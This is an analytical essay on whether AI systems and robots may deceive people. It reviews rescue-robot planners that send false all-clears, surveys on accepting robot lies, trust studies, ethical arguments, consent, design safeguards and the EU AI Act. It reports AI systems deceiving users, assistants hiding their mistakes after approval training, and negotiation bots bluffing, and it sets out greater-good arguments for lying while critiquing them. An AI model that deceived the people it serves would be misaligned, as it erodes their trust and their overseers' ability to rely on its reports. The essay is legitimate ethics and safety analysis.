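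The choice of words can hide a company's responsibility for deception. Shah and colleagues name the AI as the adversary in misalignment and the user as the adversary in misuse. A company that designs its product to deceive customers would have reason to prefer either description, because neither blames the company.

### Why better alignment may increase misuse

An agent that follows its director's wishes more faithfully will also be better at carrying out harmful ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make this point about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as hypothetical AI that surpasses humans in virtually all cognitive abilities. They argue that misaligned AGI might take power from humanity and that aligned AGI might let a few people do so. They expect present systems may face the same trade-off, with less at stake.

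One argument is that an AI system is always aligned with somebody, such as its designers, its users or all of humanity. An aligned system works towards that group's goals and may ignore everyone else's. A misaligned system is dangerous in other ways, but people can't rely on it to carry out a long plan, so alignment removes an obstacle for anyone in the group who wants to harm outsiders.

The better a planning robot understands what its user wants, the easier it is for the user to deceive others with it. Suppose a commander tells a robot to keep another team away from the east wing without saying how. A robot that interprets her words literally might stand in a doorway. One that has learned what she really wants, and has a good model of what the other team believes, could falsely tell them that the wing has already been searched.

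Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung find the same problem in techniques for aligning language models. With *representation engineering*, researchers can change a model's internal activity to make it more honest or more dishonest. Training on human feedback can teach a model to refuse harmful requests or to comply with them. The same is true of planners, since adding a minus sign to a program for legible movement makes the movement misleading.

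There are several replies, which Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept in part:

- **Include everyone.** If a system is aligned with everybody whose interests count morally, there are no outsiders to exploit. This answers the conceptual argument that alignment must enable misuse. In practice, designers can use the same alignment techniques to replace those goals with their own.
- **Align the system only partly, or with fixed goals.** A robot whose goals stay fixed at honest ones wouldn't obey a later order to lie. Nobody could easily correct the goals if they turned out to be wrong, however, so the risk of misalignment would rise again. Partial alignment could also combine both dangers if it made the system controllable enough for misuse but not safe.
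- **Build agents that resist misuse.** A capable agent might recognise a harmful order and refuse it. But users often find ways around such refusals, and people may not want to buy an assistant that resists their instructions.
- **Make behavior more robust.** Research on robustness tries to keep a system's behavior stable when it receives unusual or manipulative inputs. This makes misuse by users harder without making the system better at pursuing new goals, though it may also preserve bad goals that were there from the start.
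- **Change the rules around AI.** Independent risk assessments before release and clear liability for harm could reduce misalignment and misuse together. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider measures like these especially promising because they seldom reduce one risk by increasing the other.

They describe their overall conclusion as speculative, and they examined only a few alignment techniques. The evidence from planning supports a narrower version of that conclusion. Giving a planner a better model of what its director wants, or of what other people believe, makes it more useful for deception. Adding a penalty for lying that the director can't switch off makes it less useful for deception. With a penalty of 10 minutes, the rescue robot would tell the truth even if its commander would rather it lied to save 4 minutes.

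The robot would then be slightly less aligned by her standards. Its designer could still remove the penalty, so it protects the teammate only from people who can give the robot orders but can't change its program.

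## What people say they would accept from a lying machine

Chakraborti and Kambhampati left open whether a robot may lie for the good of its team, but they asked members of the public for their views. They recruited 147 people on Mechanical Turk, paid them a dollar each, and asked them to imagine two teammates searching an earthquake-damaged building.

### The rescue survey

Participants saw a blueprint of the building and judged three of the tricks described earlier: falsely reporting that an area is clear, blaming a detour on a door that isn't really blocked, and barricading a teammate's path so that he has to unlock another door. There were three groups:

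- 49 people imagined playing these tricks on a human teammate.
- 50 people judged a robot that played them on a human teammate.
- 48 people imagined playing them on a robot teammate.

Everyone rated seven statements on a five-point scale. Each trick had two statements. One was that the trick is fine because it helps the team or, for the blocked door, because it explains the detour better. The other was that the trick is "still fine" even though the teammate will probably find out from a replay. The seventh statement was that it is fine to explain the detour with the true summary that the left and right blocks aren't connected, even though nobody had used this fact to plan the route.

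| What participants judged | Person misleads person | Robot misleads person | Person misleads robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report that an area is clear | Split | Split | Split |
| The same, if the teammate will find out | Still split | Still split | Still split |
| White lie about a blocked door | Mostly favorable | Mostly favorable | About 60% in favor |
| The same, if the teammate will find out | No longer favorable | No longer favorable | Still favorable |
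| True summary that nobody used in planning | Over half in favor, 15% opposed | About 10 points more support | About 20 points more support |
| Barrier that changes the teammate's route | Ambivalent | More support | About 60% in favor |
| The same, if the teammate will find out | Less support | Less support | Less support, but still the most |

People split into two camps over the false all-clear, whoever was deceiving whom. They found the white lie more acceptable, perhaps because it is told to defend a plan that really is the best one, whereas the all-clear changes where the teammate searches.

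Support for the white lie mostly disappeared when a human teammate would find out, but not when the teammate was a robot. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that people didn't care whether a robot received false information. People may also expect a human teammate, but not a robot, to feel hurt or become distrustful. The question's wording could also have contributed to the drop, since asking whether something is "still" fine invites people to reconsider.

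The simplified explanation had wide support in every group. This is good news for designers who want short explanations, but the explanation is true, so this support isn't evidence that people accept lies.

### Why the survey says little about robots lying to people

Only one of the three groups considered a machine that deceives a person. Both 60% figures come from people who imagined misleading a robot, and someone who doesn't mind lying to a robot may still object if it lies to them. Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that participants were open to deception for the greater good, especially with a robotic teammate, but in that comparison the robot is the one being deceived. They don't describe any group as answering from the point of view of the person deceived.

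When they added up the answers to all seven questions, the totals for a robot misleading a person were almost identical to those for a person doing so. The totals had two peaks, one for and one against, which they interpret as a lack of public consensus. But someone who approved of the white lie and rejected the all-clear would have contributed to both peaks, so the totals don't show that people took consistent sides. The totals also include answers about the true summary, which makes support for misleading behavior look higher than it was.

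The groups were small. In a group of 50 people, a share of about half has a margin of error of 14 percentage points, and the difference between two such groups has a margin of about 20. Differences of 10 points could therefore easily be due to chance, and Chakraborti and Kambhampati report no significance tests. They called support for using the barrier against a robot "significantly positive" in the 2018 version of the paper and "relatively more positive" in the 2019 version.

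The statements about the barrier also contain a mistake. They are about whether it is fine to provide "this untrue information", but the rescuer doesn't communicate anything and the path really is blocked. Some participants may have judged the barrier itself and others may have assumed that it involved a lie, so their answers are hard to interpret.

The remaining questions state the benefit of each lie as a fact, but a planner can only predict that a lie will help, and it may be wrong. Participants also only imagined the situation, so they had nothing to lose from a bad answer.

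The survey therefore supports only a modest conclusion. Fifty online workers disagreed about whether a robot's false all-clear was acceptable and mostly accepted its white lie, until they learned that the human would find out. They judged the robot much as others judged a person.

### Risk and age

*To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Melo Cruz, Chen and colleagues at Georgia Tech and Pennsylvania State University, reports three online surveys about more familiar situations. Each survey, run in early 2023, had 100 respondents, of whom the researchers kept 86, 82 and 78. The deceiver was a person in one survey and a robot in the other two, one of which added videos. Every respondent judged four cases, in several versions that varied how calm and how capable the learner was.

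| Deception | By a person | By a robot | By a robot, with video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely encouraging a 70-year-old who is learning to sort pills | 24% | 14% | 23% |
| Falsely promising to catch a child who jumps into a pool | 29% | 18% | 33% (no video for this case) |
| Letting a 70-year-old win at the board game Connect 4 | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Letting a child win at Connect 4 | 71% | 51% | 51% |

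Each percentage is the share of all answers that accepted the deception. Most answers opposed it in the two dangerous situations, while answers about the games ranged from evenly split to clearly in favor.

People may care less about how dangerous a situation is than about whether the lie makes it more dangerous. Falsely praising someone's pill sorting can itself be dangerous, because a person who wrongly thinks they are doing it well may take the wrong dose. In all three surveys, the most common reason for ruling out this lie altogether was that mistakes could be fatal. The rescue scenarios are dangerous too, but participants were told that the lie would help the team.

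When the learner was calm and doing well, more people would deceive the child at the pool than the older adult with the pills. In the text survey about robots, 24 people accepted only the deception of the child and 5 accepted only that of the older adult. There was no significant difference when the learners were frustrated, and age rarely made a significant difference in the games. The child was always swimming and the adult was always sorting pills, so the difference may come from the activity rather than age. Melo Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these factors, and warn that the word "game" in some descriptions could also have affected the answers.

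They also conclude that people judge deception by a robot much like deception by a person. This agrees with the rescue survey but not very well with their own figures, since acceptance of letting the child win fell from 71% to 51% when the deceiver was a robot. Each person gave about three answers in this case, and those answers aren't independent, but even with only one answer counted per person, a 20-point gap between groups of this size is unlikely to be chance. People may expect a robot to play honestly or see less point in its kindness.

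### What the machine is deceiving people about

The philosopher John Danaher distinguishes three kinds of robot deception. A robot can deceive people about the outside world, hide a capacity it has, or pretend to have an inner state it lacks. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people to each read one story, then rate their approval from −100 to +100 and how deceptive the robot was from 0 to 100.

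| Story | Average approval | Average deceptiveness |
|---|---|---|
| A care robot lies to an elderly woman, Maria, about her dead husband to spare her feelings | +22.7 | 62.4 |
| A robot in a shop acts as if it is in pain while moving something heavy | −39.3 | 60.4 |
| A cleaning robot in a rented home secretly records the guests | −74.6 | 78.3 |

People found the lie to Maria and the pretended pain about equally deceptive, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of the pretense. So people can judge something deceptive without judging it wrong. Their explanations suggest why they approve of some deceptions and not others. When asked to justify the robot's behavior, 58% of those who read about Maria mentioned protecting her from harm or sparing her feelings. For the recording, only 24% gave one of the common justifications, such as security, and 58 of the 161 readers said that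 nothing could justify it.

Each type of deception appeared in only one story, so these results don't show that people mind lies less than hidden capacities. The lie to Maria was for her benefit, while the recording served the property's owner and invaded the guests' privacy. A robot that lied to Maria to get her money would also be deceiving her about the outside world, and would presumably get a much lower rating.

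The recording story is much like the earlier one about the robot that photographs papers during a delivery. About 80% of readers said someone besides the cleaning robot was being deceptive, usually the property's owner or manager. Only about a fifth said this about the lie to Maria. People evidently look for a human deceiver when it is obvious from the story who benefits.

All of these answers are about imagined robots. In AIhub's *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (2024), Rosero says studies of written stories provide baseline findings that further experiments can confirm or dispute. He expects experiments with real or simulated robots to show more about how people react.

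### Enjoying a deception and trusting the deceiver

Kim and colleagues tested 91 people with a Turkish ice cream robot, which repeatedly snatches a cone away before handing it over. They lost one person's data to an equipment failure. Participants knew that a robot would hand them something, but not that it would tease them.

Participants enjoyed the robot's teasing but trusted it less, and both effects were large. Kim and colleagues measure each effect as the share of variation in ratings explained by the type of handover, after setting aside differences due to other factors, and count anything above 0.14 as large. The share was 0.45 for pleasure and 0.42 for engagement, compared with 0.50 for both reliability and perceived safety. It was only 0.15 for ethics, which suggests that people saw the robot mainly as unreliable and only secondarily as unethical.

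Kim and colleagues also asked how much people would pay for an ice cream from the robot. Overall, the teasing made no significant difference. The group with the longest routine would have paid $9.87 after the teasing and $4.59 after a plain handover, but the answers varied so much that Kim and colleagues advise caution. Lower trust didn't make people value the ice cream less. Someone can like a deceptive performance and still not want the same robot to do a more dangerous task for them.

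This is one robot and one brief encounter. Esposito, Rossi and Rossi (2025), in *Deception in HRI and its Implications*, reviewed 16 experiments in human-robot interaction (HRI), leaving out studies in which people merely watched or imagined somebody else being deceived. Several of these experiments found a loss of trust:

- In a driving simulation by Rogers, Webber and Howard, a robot lied about police on the road. Trust fell after people learned of the lie, whichever apology the robot gave.
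- Wijnen, Coenen and Grzyb had a robot deny its own mistake and blame its human partner. The 14 participants then entrusted it with fewer tokens in a game.
- Rossi and Rossi had a robot give wrong suggestions in a memory card game. Players considered it less reliable and became less willing to follow its advice.

The card game is the weakest evidence of the three, because bad advice would lower trust even if it were an honest mistake. Misleading robot movements also lowered trust, both in Dragan's study and in the one by Ayub and colleagues.

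Other experiments had different results. Vázquez and colleagues used a robot referee that secretly balanced the wins in a whack-a-mole game. Trust fell when players went from honest to rigged rounds and rose when they went the other way. Learning about the lies didn't reduce their wish to play again. Winkle and colleagues tested an exercise robot that claimed to share its user's preferences or to be excited about working together. Most people thought it was either not deceptive or acceptably deceptive, and they rated it more trustworthy than a robot that made no such claims. They also did more exercise repetitions with it.

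The organisers of an August 2026 workshop claim, in IEEE RO-MAN's *Towards Ethical Deception (TED) in HRI*, that white lies and deliberate errors can foster trust. The exercise robot fits this claim, but many of its users didn't believe it was deceiving them. Trust that depends on people not noticing a deception is a poor reason to deceive them, since it may disappear once they find out. Melo Cruz and colleagues, summarising earlier research, say that most studies found lower trust among people who knew a robot had deceived them.

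### Comparing acceptance with loss of trust

Only two of the 16 experiments that Esposito and colleagues reviewed, the ones with the referee and the exercise robot, measured both trust and the acceptability of deception. Comparisons between trust and acceptability therefore mostly involve different people, different robots and different lies. Discovery does matter in both kinds of research. Support for the white lie in the rescue survey fell when the human teammate would find out about it, and trust fell in the driving simulation when people learned they had been deceived.

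People can also accept a robot's lie and still trust the robot less, as some players in Dragan's game did. These reactions are consistent because people judge whether a lie is acceptable by its purpose and consequences. Their trust depends on whether they expect the robot's next statement to be true, and even a kind lie is evidence that it might not be.

A designer who relies only on acceptance surveys will miss the time a team can lose after someone discovers a lie. In the earlier example, a rescue robot saved 4 minutes by lying. Suppose the teammate finds out and then spends 2 minutes checking each of the robot's next three reports, all true. The checks take 6 minutes, which is 2 more than the lie saved, even if the teammate agrees that the lie was well meant.

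### Why acceptance doesn't settle what is permissible

Melo Cruz and colleagues are rightly cautious, saying that they aren't necessarily claiming it is ethical for a robot to deceive anyone. They offer their data for programming a robot's decisions if someone establishes, on other grounds, that deception is justified in a particular situation.

The people who answer a survey usually aren't the people the robot will deceive. If 60% of respondents approve of a white lie, the robot may still tell it to someone who agrees with the other 40%, and a majority can't waive that person's claim to be told the truth. Even someone who agrees with a general statement in a survey hasn't thereby consented to a particular deception.

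Acceptance also depends on how researchers ask. In another of the reviewed experiments, Shim and Arkin had a robot react happily to older adults' answers in a thinking and movement task, even after repeated mistakes. Participants found it hard to judge broad statements, such as that a robot may misrepresent information to help people. Acceptance rose slightly when the researchers named a setting, such as medicine or search and rescue, and said that the deception would only benefit humans. As in the rescue survey, that condition leaves out much of the moral problem, because someone has to decide what counts as a benefit and may get it wrong.

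People can mistake a robot's deception for a malfunction. Short and colleagues had a robot cheat at rock-paper-scissors. People saw deliberate cheating when the robot changed its gesture after seeing the player's, but more often thought it had malfunctioned when it announced the wrong result. If people take a lie for a fault, their tolerance of it is weak evidence that they accept being lied to.

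Disapproval doesn't show that a deception is wrong, either. People rated the ice cream robot as less ethical after it teased them harmlessly and then offered them the cone, though it is hard to see how it wronged them. Designers can use a survey to learn which deceptions will cause anger or distrust, and to find objections they hadn't thought of. Whether those objections are good depends on the reasons behind them, such as the danger of a wrong dose or the guests' privacy, and these reasons would count even if most respondents had overlooked them.

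## Whether designers may build systems that deceive

Designers have to weigh the reasons for and against letting a machine lie to people, because surveys can't settle whether it should be allowed to. Most of these reasons come from older debates about lying between people. Machines complicate the question because the designer of a planner decides in advance, for every copy of the program, when it is allowed to deceive.

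### The greater-good argument

Utilitarians judge an act by its consequences for everyone, so they would permit a false report if it lets a rescue team search a building faster and save more people. Chakraborti and Kambhampati add that a human rescuer may find it painful to lie to a colleague, whereas a robot needn't feel bad, so the team gets the benefit without that distress. They also point out that a machine with better sensors and more computing power may sometimes have to make decisions for the whole team, and they ask whether people should then defer to it as patients defer to doctors.

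A planner without feelings is spared the discomfort of lying, but the person it deceives is no better off. A human rescuer's reluctance to lie is also useful because it discourages lies that gain very little, whereas a planner without a penalty for lying will lie even to save a second.

A robot's better knowledge is a good reason to let it lead, but it can usually lead by giving honest instructions. The greater-good argument for deception therefore needs a case in which telling the truth would have worse results than deceiving, for example because there is no time to answer objections or because the listener would use the truth to hurt someone.

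### Whether social robots need to be able to lie

Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, and Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, made a broader case for deceptive robots in a chapter of the 2017 book *Robot Ethics 2.0*. According to Danaher's *Robot Betrayal*, they hold that every conversation has *standing norms*, shared expectations such as telling the truth or being polite. A speaker deceives by breaking these norms to serve an ulterior end. Isaac and Bridewell think this end sometimes matters more than the norm.

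Their best example, from an interview with Gizmodo, is a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbid a robot to let a human come to harm. A robot that can't lie can only stay silent, which may not help the victim much, while one that can lie could send the murderer the wrong way. Danaher mentions the human parallel of someone who lies to the Nazi authorities about the Jews hiding in their basement. Most people would consider the liar a hero.

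The example shows that a complete ban on lying could lead to someone's death, but not that a robot may lie to the people it works with. A designer could permit lies to attackers and forbid all others. The robot would then need a reliable way to recognise attackers, and somebody might trick it into treating an honest person as one.

Isaac and Bridewell also argue that small deceptions help people get along. Colleagues compliment each other's haircuts and feign interest in each other's sports teams, and robots that did the same would seem more like us and fit into a team more easily. But tact often doesn't require a lie. In one of their examples, a friend asks what you thought of their poem and you reply that it must have taken a lot of work. Isaac and Bridewell consider this evasion within the normal standards of conversation.

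Another example is the "Scotty Principle" (named after the engineer in *Star Trek*) of tripling your estimate of how long a job will take. Bridewell says this makes you look efficient and protects your supervisor from planning too tightly. An honest robot could provide the same protection by saying the job should take 10 minutes but might take 30. If it says only "30 minutes", the supervisor may send a second robot to help with a job that the first would have finished in 10.

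Seeming human also makes a robot better at deceiving people. Danaher describes this worry, raised by Brenda Leong and Evan Selinger, who cite psychological research showing that people respond automatically to humanlike features. For instance, a robot's eyes could appear to look away while a hidden camera keeps recording. Bridewell plays down such dangers, arguing that nobody forces us to believe what we hear and that we can judge each message by its source and content. That argument is less reassuring for a planner with a mental model, which would choose the message most likely to pass our judgment.

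Danaher also asks whose ends the deception serves. In many cases, it will serve those of the designer or manufacturer. A friend who praises your haircut probably wants to please you, but a chain of salons may have its robot praise your haircut to sell you another one.

### Kant, Bok and the unknown effects of a lie

Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that lying is always wrong. They argue that a liar relies on a practice that would collapse if everyone lied for the same reason. If every rescue robot sent a false all-clear whenever this saved time, nobody would act on an all-clear, and sending one would no longer save time. They also argue that a lie uses someone's reasoning for a purpose they've had no chance to accept. For example, a teammate who is deceived into searching the right-hand side, and who would have objected, never gets to say so.

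The murderer is the usual counterexample. Kant insisted that one may not lie even to him, but few philosophers agree. The second argument still supports a weaker claim, that lying needs a justification that honesty doesn't. Saving a few minutes seems too little to justify a lie. The argument also applies to deception without statements, such as barricading a teammate's path, which a rule against lying alone would allow.

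The philosopher Sissela Bok raises a different problem, which she calls *cumulative harm*. Each lie may do more good than harm on its own, but repeated lying gradually destroys the trust that later messages depend on. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that this is a problem for the greater-good argument, since most people will deal with the same machines over long periods. *Social robot deception and the culture of trust* (2021) makes a similar point about society and calls for researchers to pay more attention to the long-term consequences of deception by robots.

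Machines can make cumulative harm worse because many of them run the same program. In the previous section's example, a lie saved 4 minutes, and a teammate who discovered it spent 6 minutes on extra checks. A single robot's lie therefore saves time on average if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. Now suppose that 50 robots each tell one such lie and that a single discovery makes all 50 teammates carry out the checks. The lies save 200 minutes and the checks take 300, so the lies save time on average only if the chance that at least one is discovered is below two thirds. If the chances are independent, each lie's chance of discovery must be below about 2%.

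A designer might answer Bok by including trust in the planner's objective. Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that deception is hard to justify in repeated interactions between people and machines unless trust can be quantified. But if the objective counts lost trust only when a lie is discovered, the planner will choose lies that are hard to discover. To avoid this, the designer has to penalise the deception itself.

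The planner also can't be sure what its lie will cause, which Chakraborti and Kambhampati identify as the main concern of those who reject the greater-good argument. Searching for the best lie makes the problem worse. Suppose the honest message and each of 12 possible lies would lead to a 46-minute search, but the planner's estimates for the lies are a few minutes too high or too low. It will choose the lie with the lowest estimate, which is probably too low, and the lie won't save the time it expected.

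Telling the truth can have unexpected results too, but it leaves the listener with correct facts, which help them notice when a plan is going wrong. Someone who has been lied to has to correct the plan using false information. This is a good argument against lies with small expected gains, but a weak one in the murderer's case, where the truth would almost certainly be disastrous.

### Lies where nobody has invited trust

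*When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* takes a position between these two sides. It holds that a lie is unethical if and only if it breaches trust the speaker has invited. A speaker invites trust when, given the conventions of their culture, it is rational for the listener to believe the speaker has at least implicitly assured them that they can rely on the speaker not to lie.

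The paper's main example is the sale of a used car. The dealer says nobody can buy this car in the area for less than $25,000 and offers it for $24,500. The customer claims a budget of $20,000. Both are lying about the price they would accept, but neither expects the other to take these statements literally, so neither breaches the other's trust. But if the dealer falsely says mechanics have recently certified the airbags, the lie is unethical, because customers conventionally rely on what dealers tell them about safety.

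The paper defends this distinction with three principles:

- **Generalisation.** Negotiators can all lie about their price limits and still make deals. If every dealer lied about safety, customers would stop believing such statements.
- **Autonomy.** People who haggle know that the other side may bluff, and accept this risk. Someone who asks about airbags hasn't accepted a similar risk.
- **Utility.** Bluffing about prices tends to benefit both sides. A lie about safety may occasionally do so too, but it still fails the other two tests.

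Refusing to bluff can even prevent a sale. In another example, a dealer truthfully says $32,000 is the lowest possible price, but the customer assumes there is room to negotiate, offers $26,000 and leaves disappointed.

An economic model in the paper explains why. A seller gains α dollars from each extra dollar of exaggeration, where α, between 0 and 1, is how strongly the buyer's estimate of the car's value depends on what the seller says. So the seller benefits from exaggerating until the next dollar would do α worth of damage to their reputation. Buyers who know this subtract the usual exaggeration and aren't misled on average. But they also subtract it from an honest seller's claims, which puts the honest seller at a disadvantage.

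This reasoning requires buyers to know how much the seller exaggerates. They may not know this about a chatbot, and the paper acknowledges that people might trust one about prices as well as safety. Buyers also can't look for warning signs in a chatbot's face or posture. Conventions differ between countries, too. The paper claims that price bluffing is permissible in the United States but not in Scandinavia, where people expect fuller disclosure. It proposes surveys to find out what people expect from machines.

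Under this test, a rescue robot may not lie to its teammate even to give a simpler reason for a good plan, because a report over the team's radio clearly invites trust. The test is more lenient towards negotiation programs that Facebook researchers trained in 2017, which learned to feign interest in something worthless so they could later give it up as a "compromise". If the other person knows that they are haggling and that the program may bluff, the bluff probably breaches no trust.

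The test has two weaknesses. If shopping chatbots lied so often that nobody believed them, their lies would no longer count as unethical, even though customers would have lost a useful source of information. The test also seems to condemn the lie to the murderer, because that lie works only if he has reason to trust the robot. The paper concedes that there may be counterexamples. Inviting someone's trust is therefore a strong reason not to lie to them, but a lie isn't acceptable just because no trust was invited.

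Danaher is most concerned about robots that hide their own capacities, which he calls betrayal. He considers lies about the outside world much less interesting ethically. Such lies can still be more dangerous in a particular case, as when a robot falsely says that an area is clear. But someone who knows that robots can be wrong about the world can at least check, whereas people can't take precautions against a camera they don't know the robot has.

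### The comparison with doctors and patients

Doctors have long deceived patients for the patients' own good. Chakraborti and Kambhampati cite the *Decorum*, an ancient text attributed to Hippocrates, which advises physicians to conceal most things from their patients because many have got worse after learning about their condition. In the nineteenth century, the physician Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that a patient has no more right to all the truth than to all the medicine in the doctor's saddlebag. Chakraborti and Kambhampati admit that their own position on robots is "similarly patronizing".

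They say that doctors deceive mainly to hide mistakes or to soften bad news. They set the first reason aside and see a parallel with machines in the second, where the doctor knows more than the patient and fears that the truth will impede recovery. But hiding mistakes matters at least as much for machines, since the assistants trained on user approval learned to do it. Support for withholding bad news has also fallen considerably among both doctors and patients.

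Placebos are a better argument for deception, because a treatment with no active ingredient can relieve symptoms if the patient believes in it. Even so, medical ethics limits them to rare cases in which three conditions hold:

1. Patients with this condition often respond to placebos.
2. The alternatives are ineffective or risky.
3. The patient strongly needs some kind of prescription.

The rescue robot's lies would usually fail the second condition, because the robot could send a slightly longer true message instead. Placebos also stop working once patients learn that doctors commonly use them, which is an example of the cumulative harm Bok describes.

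Courts pushed medicine towards consent. In *Slater v Baker and Stapleton* (1767), an English court held two practitioners liable for rebreaking a patient's healing leg without his consent. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a surgeon hadn't warned his patient that her back operation carried a 1–2% risk of serious nerve damage, and the damage occurred. The House of Lords held him liable even though the warning wouldn't have made the operation safer. The patient didn't have to prove that she would never have had the operation if he had warned her.

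In *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, Chakraborti and Kambhampati go further and say that courts have almost always ruled against doctors when deception led to failed treatment. These two cases don't support such a broad claim, since neither decision depended on a lie. *Chester v Afshar* is more relevant to omissions, such as when a planner leaves out a small risk to keep its explanation short.

The comparison fails mainly because defenders of medical deception hoped to restore the patient's autonomy, meaning their health and independence, and believed that the truth could sometimes get in the way. Patients also broadly knew their role and expected the unequal relationship to end when they recovered. Chakraborti and Kambhampati recognise that people's relationships with machines generally lack this dynamic. A rescuer isn't ill, and the robot's lie takes away some of his control over the search without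 giving him more later. The lie also serves the team, whereas a doctor's lie was supposed to serve the patient.

Care robots for people with dementia are a harder case. Human carers already use several forms of deception to limit distress, and *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (2023) discusses whether robots should copy them. It reaches no clear consensus on whether these techniques are acceptable or effective, and advises that robots should act to improve people's emotional and physical well-being. A lie may comfort someone with dementia but can't usually restore their independence, so carers have to justify it by the comfort alone, often without being able to get meaningful consent.

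### Whether people can consent in advance

Chakraborti and Kambhampati ask what a patient is agreeing to if the doctor won't reveal the whole truth. The same problem arises with a robot. If it asks a person for permission to say that the left-hand door is blocked when it isn't, the person won't believe the lie. If it asks only for permission to deceive them whenever this helps the team, they can't know what they are accepting.

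Consent can work for a request somewhere between these two. People in a placebo-controlled trial agree that they may receive an inactive pill. They don't know which pill they are getting, but they know what they might be wrong about, why and for how long, and they can leave. Similarly, the owner of a personal assistant could ask it to exaggerate the calories in their snacks for a month, and would know about the arrangement while being deceived about particular numbers.

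Even with this kind of consent, deception makes the person less able to rely on true messages. Suppose a rescue robot sends one false all-clear for every 20 true ones. A teammate who has agreed to this knows that any area the robot reports as clear has about a 5% chance (1 in 21) of being unsearched. He must either accept the risk or recheck areas, which could take more time than the lies save.

One person cannot consent to deception on behalf of another. A person trapped in an area, for example, has not agreed that rescuers may falsely call it clear. Employees may also agree to deception because they fear losing their jobs, which is a poor form of consent.

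Chakraborti and Kambhampati conclude that designers should either avoid deceptive behavior or obtain consent to it at the start and expect it to affect later interactions. Avoiding it looks better for a rescue team, because its members need to act on each other's reports without checking them. Consent is more plausible for games, and for personal assistants whose owners bear the consequences themselves.

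### What designers are responsible for

Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that the algorithms behind their deceptive planners were developed with the best of intentions, but accept that they should consider what happens when people use the algorithms differently.

Good intentions are a reasonable excuse for a use that nobody could have foreseen, but a much weaker one once the designer has described that use in print. The paper calls on researchers to reflect on their responsibility but doesn't say what they should do differently. It ends with wonder at the new territory that such machines open up.

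Kambhampati told ASU News, in *When is it OK for AI to lie?*, that because people make these systems, "we can control when they can and cannot fabricate". Developers have that control when they write a planner's search procedure and decide who can change it. They have less control when a system learns to lie from being trained on approval, and they lose it once other people have the code.

Bridewell thinks the most important measure is ethical training for computer scientists and roboticists, so that they understand the social effects of what they build. He also wants developers of deceptive robots to know several ethical traditions, including virtue ethics and Buddhist ethics. Training would help those who haven't thought about deception, but it wouldn't settle what to do about a method whose dangers its inventors already understand.

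### Whether publishing the methods helps defence or abuse

Arkin noted in *The Ethics of Robotic Deception* that people had until recently shown little concern about robots' potential to deceive. Publishing methods for robotic deception can draw attention to the danger. It can also help engineers build defences, because detecting a lie requires some of the same abilities as telling one. Bridewell gives the example of a salesperson who says that a car's high mileage means it will last a long time. To recognise the lie, a robot has to represent its own belief that high mileage is bad and also represent that the salesperson believes the same.

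*"Robot Steganography"?* (2021) describes work on defences against deception, including Isaac and Bridewell's suggestion that a robot could model other people's minds to detect ulterior motives and avoid manipulation. Another group built a system that detects human lies from eye movements, response times and eloquence. But these examples protect robots from people. A person facing a lying robot can't rely on its response times if the designer controls the delay.

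Keeping deceptive planners secret would achieve little unless researchers also kept the useful, honest versions secret. A paper that explains how to make an honest planner deceptive therefore gives an abuser little new information, and buyers and inspectors can learn from it what to look for.

Publication is harder to justify when researchers release a finished deceptive system, especially one they have tuned on real people for a particular purpose such as selling insurance. This saves an abuser the most expensive work, and Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that a general warning may not help the people targeted much. Researchers could reasonably publish the mechanism, its success rate and a way to detect it, and give the tuned system only to people who are testing defences.

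### Design rules

In *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI*, Babel, Saunderson and Rismani want designers of humanlike machines to ask what is functionally necessary, socially appropriate and ethically permissible. Asking about necessity first would eliminate many of the lies described so far, because a short honest message would work as well. For the rest, designers can choose among several safeguards.

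Designers could allow only true updates, which is the truth rule in the original explanation search and the closest match to the Kantian position. The rule is easy to inspect, but it permits misleading truths. It also prevents lies to attackers, so a robot that may face attackers needs either an exception or the option of refusing to answer.

**Charge for false beliefs.** A designer can extend the earlier penalty on false beliefs by rewarding corrections. Each message then costs 1 per update, plus λ for every false belief it creates and minus λ for every one it corrects. In the swimming-pool example, the true explanation needed two updates and corrected two false beliefs, while the lie needed one update and added a false belief. The scores are

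truth: 2 − 2λ

lie: 1 + λ

so the planner tells the truth whenever λ is greater than 1/3. Unlike a ban, this rule permits a lie if the gain is large enough, which suits the greater-good argument. A designer should give some beliefs more weight than others, because a mistake about whether an area has been searched matters more than one about the colour of a door.

A robot that gives the shortest explanation could also disclose what it left out, for example by saying that the person's map contains three other errors and offering to list them. It should mention any error that could affect the person's safety, even if the person doesn't ask. Most explanations would stay short, but the listener would know that they are incomplete.

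A system should deceive a person only if that person has agreed to a particular kind of deception, for a stated purpose and period. It should be honest by default, and the person should be able to withdraw consent at any time without asking the manufacturer.

For each message, the system can record what its own model contained, what it predicted the listener would believe, and the score of the best honest alternative. An investigator could then see, for example, that a robot lied to save 4 minutes, and find out who set its objective. The planner must not be able to edit this record. Designers could also show people the record afterwards, and a designer who would dislike doing so has a reason to reconsider the lie.

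These safeguards can be combined. A sensible minimum for a rescue robot would be to ban false statements, penalize causing false beliefs in other ways, and record every message. A bluffing game needs fewer safeguards because the players know what kind of deception to expect.

### The European Union's prohibition

The EU's AI Act restricts deceptive systems by law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* reproduces the relevant provision, Article 5(1)(a). The German regulator, in Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, explains that its conditions are cumulative, so a practice is illegal only if it meets all of them:

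1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
4. As a result, they take a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have taken.
5. This causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

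The European Commission's first proposal covered only subliminal techniques. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, amendments from the European Parliament led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques.

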